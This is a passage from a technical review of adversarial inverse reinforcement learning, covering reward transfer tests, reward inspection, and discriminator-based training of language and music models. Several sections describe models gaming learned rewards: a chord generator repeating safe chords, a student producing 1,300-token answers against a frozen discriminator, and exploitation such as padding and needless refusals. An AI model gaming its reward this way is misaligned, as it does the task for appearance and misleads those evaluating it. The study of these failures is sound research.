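In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues attribute AIRL's poor transfer to the reinforcement learning algorithm. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a successor to TRPO that learns only from the current policy's experience, and then training the new agent with SAC, which learns more from each step by reusing old experience.

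They tested this on five pairs of environments. Three are mazes, ranging from one where a wall moves to the other side, as in Fu and colleagues' test, to one where the target maze has several walls. The other two change the ant, either by disabling two legs, as Fu and colleagues did, or by doubling the length of all its legs. For each pair, they learned the reward with PPO or SAC and then trained new agents with PPO or SAC, running each of the four combinations with five seeds. The recommended combination, PPO for the reward and SAC for the new agents, did best overall and came close to an oracle trained with SAC in all five pairs. Using PPO for both steps worked well in the simplest maze. Rewards learned with SAC did badly, whichever algorithm trained the new agents. The paper plots the returns but doesn't give them as numbers, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

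The four combinations allow a fair comparison of the rewards because the same algorithm trains new agents on both the reward learned with PPO and the one learned with SAC. Any consistent difference between those agents must then come from the rewards. The results are therefore good evidence that the algorithm used during adversarial training affects the learned reward.

The gain from training the new agent with SAC is harder to interpret, because SAC might improve an agent's return by the same proportion on the true reward. Suppose switching from PPO to SAC raises the new agent's return from 100 to 400 and the oracle's from 250 to 1,000. The recovered reward then yields 40% of the oracle's return both times, and the whole improvement comes from SAC. Zhang and colleagues trained their only oracle with SAC, so they can't make this comparison.

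Other results suggest that the oracle would gain a lot from SAC. On the disabled ant, Arnob's oracle, trained with SAC, scored more than three times as much as Fu and colleagues' oracle, trained with TRPO. If PPO behaves like TRPO here, an agent trained with PPO on a perfect reward would also appear to fail when compared with an oracle trained with SAC. An oracle trained with PPO would show whether the rewards learned with PPO needed SAC or PPO can't learn these tasks well.

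The published explanations for SAC's bad rewards are weaker than the experiment. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues point to the bonus that SAC gives for random behaviour. Write d(s) for the difference that the change of reward makes to the value of a state, and α for the size of the bonus. They derive

r′(s) = r(s) + γ · E[d(s′)] − d(s) + γα · E[log π(a′|s′)]

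where r is the true reward, r′ the learned one, π the expert's policy, and a′ the action it takes in the next state. The last term depends on the expert's policy, which depends on the training dynamics, so the learned reward does too.

The term appears because the derivation includes the bonus for the learner but not for the expert. If both value randomness equally, the same term appears in the equations for r and r′ and cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. Fu and colleagues assume this in their proof, so it has no such term. Using PPO instead of SAC doesn't remove the bonus, because AIRL's training reward, f − log π, already contains one. A mismatch between the expert and the learner can still distort the reward, but this isn't specific to SAC.

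The later paper's explanation is instead the variance of SAC's updates. An algorithm that learns from old data can correct for the change in policy by weighting each step with π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where π_b is the policy that collected the data. As the two policies become more different, these weights vary more, and so do the updates. The calculation is right for algorithms that use such weights, but standard SAC doesn't use them. It estimates the value of the next state with an action newly sampled from the current policy. PPO does use such a ratio, because it makes several updates on each batch of data.

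Rewards learned with SAC may also fail because the agent becomes good too quickly for the discriminator to learn much about bad behaviour. McKinney and colleagues' results suggest this explanation, though neither paper tests it. To improve imitation with SAC, Zhang and colleagues let the policy train for several iterations after each update of the discriminator. McKinney and colleagues also gave the original agent more training between updates of the reward, and found that the agent improved but the reward became worse for training new agents. The transfer experiments lack a retraining control, which would help here. If a reward learned with SAC can't train a new ant with four working legs, the disabled legs aren't the cause of the failure. Replacing SAC with an algorithm that reuses old experience but has no bonus for randomness would show which of these two features matters.

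Readers who want to repeat the experiment also need to know which function to freeze. As printed, the algorithm in the later paper gives the new agent the discriminator's full reward, f − log π, instead of g alone. The shaping inside f is harmless, but the − log π term rewards actions that the old policy rarely took if π is the old policy, and is just another bonus for randomness if π is the new agent's own policy.

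The design of the policy network may also affect the result. Arnob tried SAC with a more flexible policy architecture called MCP, which improved both imitation and transfer in his other experiments. This version also failed on the disabled ant.

### A table with numbers from two papers

Ni and colleagues also ran the disabled-ant test. The table puts their results next to the matching ones from Fu and colleagues.

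| Trained on, or moved | Ni: ant | Fu: ant | Fu: maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 | −29.9 |
| AIRL reward, state-only | 130.3 | 130.3 | −8.82 |
| MaxEnt IRL reward | 145.5 | | |
| f-IRL reward | 141.1 | | |
| True reward (oracle) | 315.5 | 315.5 | −8.45 |

The score of −29.9 for GAIL's old policy is evidently a copying error, since that is Fu and colleagues' result for the maze. The error lowers f-IRL's score only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.50 on a scale where GAIL's old policy is 0 and the oracle is 1.

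The AIRL and oracle scores match Fu and colleagues' to the last digit, so Ni and colleagues must have copied these too. Their own version of AIRL could hardly have produced the score of 130.3, because its agents scored 0.00 on the ordinary ant. Copying a published baseline is common and saves computing, but the table therefore compares agents from different experiments. Ni and colleagues name SAC as their base algorithm, while Fu and colleagues used TRPO.

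If the new agents did train with SAC, the oracle should have too. Assuming the two versions of the disabled ant are the same, f-IRL's 141.1 is only 13% of the achievable return when measured against Arnob's 1,089, not the 45% implied by the table.

The lead of 11 to 15 points over AIRL is also too small to support a ranking. The table gives no spread between runs, and when Qureshi, Yip and Boots repeated the test with AIRL's state-only reward, they got 175.5. AIRL's score therefore differed by 45 points between the two papers, three times the largest lead in this table. Ni and colleagues' results support the more modest claim that agents trained on the f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL rewards learned to move the disabled ant forward, while GAIL's old policy did not.

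### Inspecting the reward directly

Since a new agent's return depends on so much besides the reward, it makes sense to examine the reward itself. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tried three ways of doing this for rewards that take images as input:

- A gradient map shows how much the reward would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker.
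- An occlusion map comes from blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the reward changes.
- A counterfactual input is an image that someone has made to test a particular guess about the reward.

They trained their rewards to predict the true reward directly, on steps from an expert policy. This should be easier than inferring a reward from demonstrations, so inferred rewards may well have the same mistakes they found.

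In Michaud and colleagues' simplest environment, the agent walks to a goal tile in one of two corners and gets a reward of 1 for covering it. The gradient map showed that the learned reward depended almost entirely on the image after the step. This was suspicious because the agent hides the goal by standing on it, so the environment's own code has to use the earlier image to locate the goal. They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 if not, and counterfactual images confirmed this. The learned reward was about 1 with no goal anywhere, and about 0 with two goals, one of which the agent had just reached. With many goals, it was strongly negative.

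Michaud and colleagues then trained new agents in an environment with a goal in both corners. The learned reward was now about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly negative for other steps, instead of the true 1 and 0. Yet the new agents did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, as reaching a goal still earned more than not reaching one. The learned reward would fail in other environments, such as one with an object that removes every goal when the agent touches it. The agent would then collect a learned reward of 1 at every step, while its true return would be 0. They only imagined this experiment, but the example shows a change worth testing, which a successful transfer test would not have shown.

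Their experiments with Atari games also show why the control matters. The learned reward depended mainly on the score display in Seaquest and on the ball in Breakout. The experimenters then removed the score display from both games and trained new agents on the same rewards.

| Game | Return with the true reward | Return with the learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
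| Breakout, no score | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, no score | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

In Breakout, the agent trained on the learned reward reached 39% of the oracle's return in the unchanged game and 35% with the score removed, so most of the shortfall was there before the change. In Seaquest, removing the display made the learned reward much noisier, as expected from the occlusion map, but the agent's share of the oracle's return went up. It rose because the oracle's return fell by a larger proportion than the agent's, although the true reward hadn't changed. The oracle may have done worse by chance or because the missing display made the game harder to learn. In either case, the share can rise without any improvement in the learned reward.

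Inspecting a learned reward can raise false alarms, since even a large change, such as multiplying every reward by a thousand, can leave the best policy unchanged. Inspection can also miss faults. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states is a small change that can ruin the policy, and people only find problems in the images they map or the features they suspect enough to test with counterfactuals. Inspection is still a good way to find irrelevant features, such as the block positions that misled GAIL's discriminators, and it doesn't require the true reward.

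### Measuring the distance to the true reward

When the true reward is known, one can compute how far the learned reward is from it. Subtracting them directly would penalise harmless differences in scale and shaping. EPIC, a distance that Adam Gleave and others introduced in 2021, avoids this. As McKinney and colleagues describe it, EPIC puts both rewards into a standard form that shaping doesn't affect, rescales them to the same size, and measures the remaining difference over a chosen distribution of steps.

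A simplified version of the distance can be calculated for the red and blue rooms of the previous section. The true reward is 0 in the red room and 1 in the blue one, which becomes −1 and 1 after subtracting the mean and rescaling. A learned reward of 3 and 5 also becomes −1 and 1, so its distance from the true reward is 0. The swapped reward becomes 1 and −1, so the root-mean-square difference is 2, the largest possible. A retraining control can't detect this error, but the distance can, and nobody has to guess which change in dynamics would expose it.

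But a larger distance doesn't always mean worse agents. In a 10-by-10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that EPIC distances began to grow once the original agent had trained for more than 400,000 steps, while new agents kept doing as well as before. The errors in the reward didn't affect the best route to the goal.

A learned reward can also have a serious fault when its distance from the true reward is small. Suppose a grid has 400 cells, and the true reward is 1 in half of them and −1 in the other half. The learned reward is identical except in one of the −1 cells, where it is 3. With every cell weighted equally, the simplified distance is about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2, which looks like a good match. But if an agent can reach that cell and stay there, it will do so to maximize the learned reward, and it will collect a true reward of −1 at every step. Weighting the cells by how often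 the expert visits them makes the problem worse, because the expert never visits that cell and the distance falls to 0.

In a small environment, this fault is easy to look for by listing the states with the highest learned reward and checking whether the expert would want to be in them. A large environment has too many states to list, but training a new agent is a practical way to search for the ones with high learned reward. If the new agent scores badly, watching its episodes can help show why. Lingering in a state and collecting a high learned reward there suggests a fault in the reward. An agent that collects little learned or true reward may not have learned.

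## How are language models trained against a discriminator checked?

The adversarial loop applies to language models with few changes. The policy is the language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The demonstrations are texts written by a person or a stronger model. The discriminator is usually a second language model whose last layer returns a score, either for each token or for the whole answer. Finding an equivalent of true return is harder. For maths problems with known solutions, researchers can use the share of correct answers. A request to reword an email has no such score, so researchers ask people or another language model to judge the result.

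Termination bias, a problem in control tasks, mostly disappears for language models, because the methods below give one score per answer or average the scores of its tokens. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 then gives the same reward to a short answer as to a long one. The dynamics also become trivial, since adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text, so a test cannot change them as it can by moving a wall in a control task. Making a reward state-only no longer helps, because a state that contains the whole text also contains the action that led to it, and the reward can therefore still store preferences between actions. Fu and colleagues' linked-states condition fails too, because two texts can follow from the same state only if they are identical except for their last token.

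### Imitating a teacher that supplies only text

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that returns text but not the probabilities behind it. The usual method in this situation, as *SODA* (2026) notes, is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the student to predict the teacher's text token by token. It is behavioural cloning for language models. Ye and colleagues' alternative, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a discriminator on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the loss

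−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where D is now a score of any size and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, served as the judge. It wrote a reference answer to each test prompt, then marked both that answer and the tested model's answer. A score of 50 means the two got equal marks. On prompts like those used in training, the largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. These differences are small. If the reference answer gets 8 out of 10, a score of 52.1 corresponds to about 8.7 for the student's answer. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the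 time in almost all comparisons with the untrained or fine-tuned student.

A student that outscores its teacher has done something other than imitate it, and some of GAD's lead may come from longer answers. Its answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the same student before training, and the judge's instructions listed level of detail among the criteria. The reported scores also benefit from selection, because the experimenters kept the checkpoint from each run with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers weren't too long.

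In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) reran GAD with three other judges. They also tried a variant that fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from recent training steps, much as Fu and colleagues reused data from the previous 20 rounds. The table gives average scores over four sets of prompts.

| Student | Judge | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with older answers |
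|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.0 | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-27B | 37.5 | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | 39.8 | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The variant with older answers came first under every judge. But for the Qwen student, GAD's lead over fine-tuning ranged from 1.9 points down to 0.1, depending on the judge. Absolute scores also differed, with the untrained Qwen student almost at parity under one judge and well below it under another. A judge's score can rank methods, but it is a poor substitute for true return for measuring how good the student is.

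For one run, Ma and colleagues report that GAD's discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's in 89% of new pairs, averaged over training, even though one judge rated the finished student nearly equal to the teacher. Either the remaining differences don't affect quality or the judges miss them.

Ye and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a retraining control. They fine-tuned a student, trained a discriminator on its answers, froze the discriminator, and then trained the student on that fixed reward. After about 300 steps, the student began to exploit the reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD, which kept updating its discriminator, stayed stable for thousands of steps. This suggests that the discriminator needs continual correction, as expected from McKinney and colleagues' results. But the frozen discriminator was trained on answers from only one fixed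 student. A proper control would freeze the discriminator from a finished GAD run and use it to train a new student.

### Reasoning rewards and correct answers

Exam questions allow a check much closer to true return. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose R-AIRL, which learns a reward for reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer. The discriminator outputs a probability D for a token in its context. The reward is AIRL's log D − log(1 − D), but the discriminator omits AIRL's π term and its split into g and h. R-AIRL has versions that score only the last token, every fifteenth token or every token.

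The labels also differ from GAIL's. If every trace by the model counted as a negative example, the discriminator could succeed by recognising the expert's style. So the positives are the expert's traces and any model traces that reach the same final answer. The negatives are model traces that reach a different answer and copies of expert traces with errors added, such as a changed number.

Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier, meaning a program that checks answers. But the method compares the model's final answers with the expert's, which largely replaces a verifier because a matching answer is correct whenever the expert is right. In a test with a smaller model on school maths, accuracy was 56% with this comparison and 31% without it. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks such as essays, where final answers can't be compared automatically.

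The experiments use three datasets. GSM8K contains school maths problems with human solutions. MMLU-Pro contains exam questions from many subjects and MedReason contains medical questions, both with demonstrations written by language models. The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly. The last column shows results for a model trained by reinforcement learning on whether its answers are correct, which serves as the oracle.

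| Dataset | Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, last token | R-AIRL, every token | Verified answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
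| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The last-token version beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases and always did worse than training on verified answers. Its gains over fine-tuning were 14 to 16 points on GSM8K but at most 1.7 points elsewhere, where each score is uncertain by about 2 points. The results tables omit the baseline, which is the models' accuracy before any of this training. These models had already learned to follow instructions, and fine-tuning on short human solutions may have made them worse at maths. If so, some of the gain on GSM8K could come from R-AIRL avoiding that damage.

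Training can fail badly when the discriminator scores every token, as when Qwen2.5-7B reached only 38.4% on GSM8K. Fanconi and colleagues report that in some runs the learned reward rose, or the discriminator's accuracy fell towards 50%, without a lasting gain in correct answers. This happened more often when the discriminator scored more tokens. They conclude that an accuracy near 50% is a good sign only if correctness rises too. They could tell whether it did because they had the answers, and they also used correctness on validation questions to choose which checkpoint to keep.

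They also checked the learned reward directly against correctness. It ranked a randomly chosen correct trace above a randomly chosen incorrect one between 60% and 87% of the time, depending on the model, dataset and version. In the test with the smaller model, the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18 without the answer comparison, 0.47 with it, and 0.54 with both the comparison and the added errors.

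R-AIRL has three safeguards against exploitation:

- A replay buffer holds the 50 most recent batches, so the discriminator doesn't train only on the latest behaviour.
- The discriminator gets three updates for each update of the policy.
- Clipping limits how large the reward for any token can be.

Clipping is the only one of the three with an ablation. Accuracy was between 52% and 58% with five different clipping limits and 58% with no limit, so clipping apparently did little. The other two may matter more, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

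Fanconi and colleagues never trained a new model on a frozen R-AIRL reward. They did reuse the rewards to choose among 16 answers by a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, including on datasets and with answers from a model that the reward had not trained on. Accuracy rose in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13.0 points over a random choice. (Some entries may be copying errors: the rewards learned on MedReason give exactly the same gains on the other two datasets as rewards learned on those datasets.)

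This is the closest the paper comes to a transfer test, but it is much easier than a real one because the reward only ranks 16 answers from a competent model. It is not tested on the strange texts that a new model might find by optimising it. A simple majority vote among the same answers also did well. On GSM8K, with a last-token reward learned on that dataset, choosing by reward added 11.3 points, voting added 15.6, and a vote weighted by reward added 16.4.

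The rewards could also be used to locate errors. The experimenters changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and looked for the steepest fall in reward. With the every-token version, the steepest fall was within seven tokens of the error in 55% to 81% of cases, well above chance. But the discriminator had trained on similar artificial errors, so natural mistakes might be harder to find.

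### A discriminator that restrains another reward

A discriminator can also supplement a task reward that an agent has learned to exploit. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model that produces chords while someone plays a melody. Like a language model, it generates a sequence of tokens. Its task reward came from networks that estimate how well chords fit a melody, and the model exploited it by repeating a few safe chords. Wu and colleagues added −log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is the discriminator's estimate that a chord sequence came from real songs. The discriminator can easily recognise repetitive sequences as artificial, so they receive a lower reward.

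After a warm-up, the discriminator trains only while its average reward to the policy over the last three updates is above 1, which corresponds to a D of roughly 0.63. This keeps the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, but it also makes the discriminator's score useless as a measure of progress, because the training schedule keeps pushing the score back towards that threshold.

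For a model that generates chords to accompany a melody, two measures outside the discriminator stood in for true return: how often the melody note belongs to the chord, and how diverse the chords are. Both are needed because a model can do well on the first by repeating itself endlessly and on the second by choosing chords at random. On test melodies and on a collection of songs left out of training, the model trained with the discriminator produced more varied chords than the same model trained without it, and still fitted the melody well. The diversity measure isn't fully independent of the task reward, because it compares chords using a network from that reward.

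Twelve experienced musicians also played with three of the systems. They rated the new system significantly higher than an earlier one, ReaLchords, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the discriminator, because ReaLchords was also trained on less data and without a bonus for randomness. The user study didn't include the same model trained without the discriminator.

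Simulated partners were an unreliable substitute for musicians. A model trained only by supervised learning seemed strongest when it played with a simulated partner that had learned to adapt to it, but it lost that advantage when it played with human musicians.

### Recovering a reward that a model has exploited

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from a finished model and try to recover the reward that shaped it. They compare a language model before and after reinforcement learning on a hidden reward. For each prompt, a network receives one answer by the later model and four by the earlier one, and learns to pick out the later model's answer. If that model maximised the hidden reward while staying close to the earlier one, the reward is

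R = β · log(π_after / π_before) + a constant for each prompt

where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. This is the same kind of ratio that an ideal discriminator learns. Both models stay fixed, though, so no policy is trying to fool the network while it learns.

Beigi and colleagues trained models on five known reward models, then compared each recovered reward with the hidden original and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They also trained a new model from the same starting point on each recovered reward, which is the clearest retraining control among these studies. The average hidden reward was 2.15 before training, 4.55 for the original trained models and 4.41 for the new ones. On a scale where the starting point is 0 and the original trained models are 1, the new models scored 0.94, and supervised fine-tuning on the original models' answers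 scored 0.68.

A good score here means that the recovered reward faithfully copies the hidden reward, including its faults, as detecting exploitation requires. The method splits the recovered reward into many small features and flags those that are unusually active on known examples of exploitation, such as padding or needless refusals. The total contribution of the flagged features ranked a random exploitative answer above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time. However, the method first needs 100 to 500 labelled examples, so it is of limited use for kinds of exploitation that nobody has noticed.

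In a synthetic test, Beigi and colleagues also compared the flawed reward with a more trustworthy "gold" reward. Penalising the flagged features raised the gold reward from 3.52 to 4.38 and cut the gap between the two rewards from 1.86 to 0.41. The increase in the gold reward is better evidence of improvement than the recovered reward's score, which the penalty had changed.

### Checks that these studies did not run

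None of the adversarial studies trained a new model from scratch on the frozen reward from a finished run. Beigi and colleagues' control passed, but their reward came from two fixed models. It is unknown whether a reward from GAD or R-AIRL could train a second student, even on the original prompts.

The studies also don't report training a new discriminator on the finished model, which would show what the old one had missed. They don't test whether the discriminator can recognise the expert from the first few tokens. In robot videos, the equivalent test on the opening frames exposed irrelevant features. R-AIRL's answer comparison and added errors are meant to prevent reliance on style, but they don't rule it out.

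Ye et al. and Fanconi et al. chose checkpoints using the same kind of score that they report. Neither study shows how good the model would be if a user had to choose a checkpoint without a judge or an answer key. Hussenot et al. studied this kind of selection for control tasks.

No study tested whether the learned reward still works when the environment's dynamics change. A single written answer involves no dynamics to change, so the closest substitutes are new prompts or a new student model. But a model that uses a search engine or talks with a person has an environment that responds to it. Wu and colleagues came closest to a transfer test. They tested their finished accompaniment model with a fixed melody and with a simulated partner that reacts to its chords, which corresponds to running the old policy in a changed environment. A transfer test would freeze the learned reward, use it to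 train a new accompanist with a partner that reacts differently, and then ask musicians to play with that accompanist.
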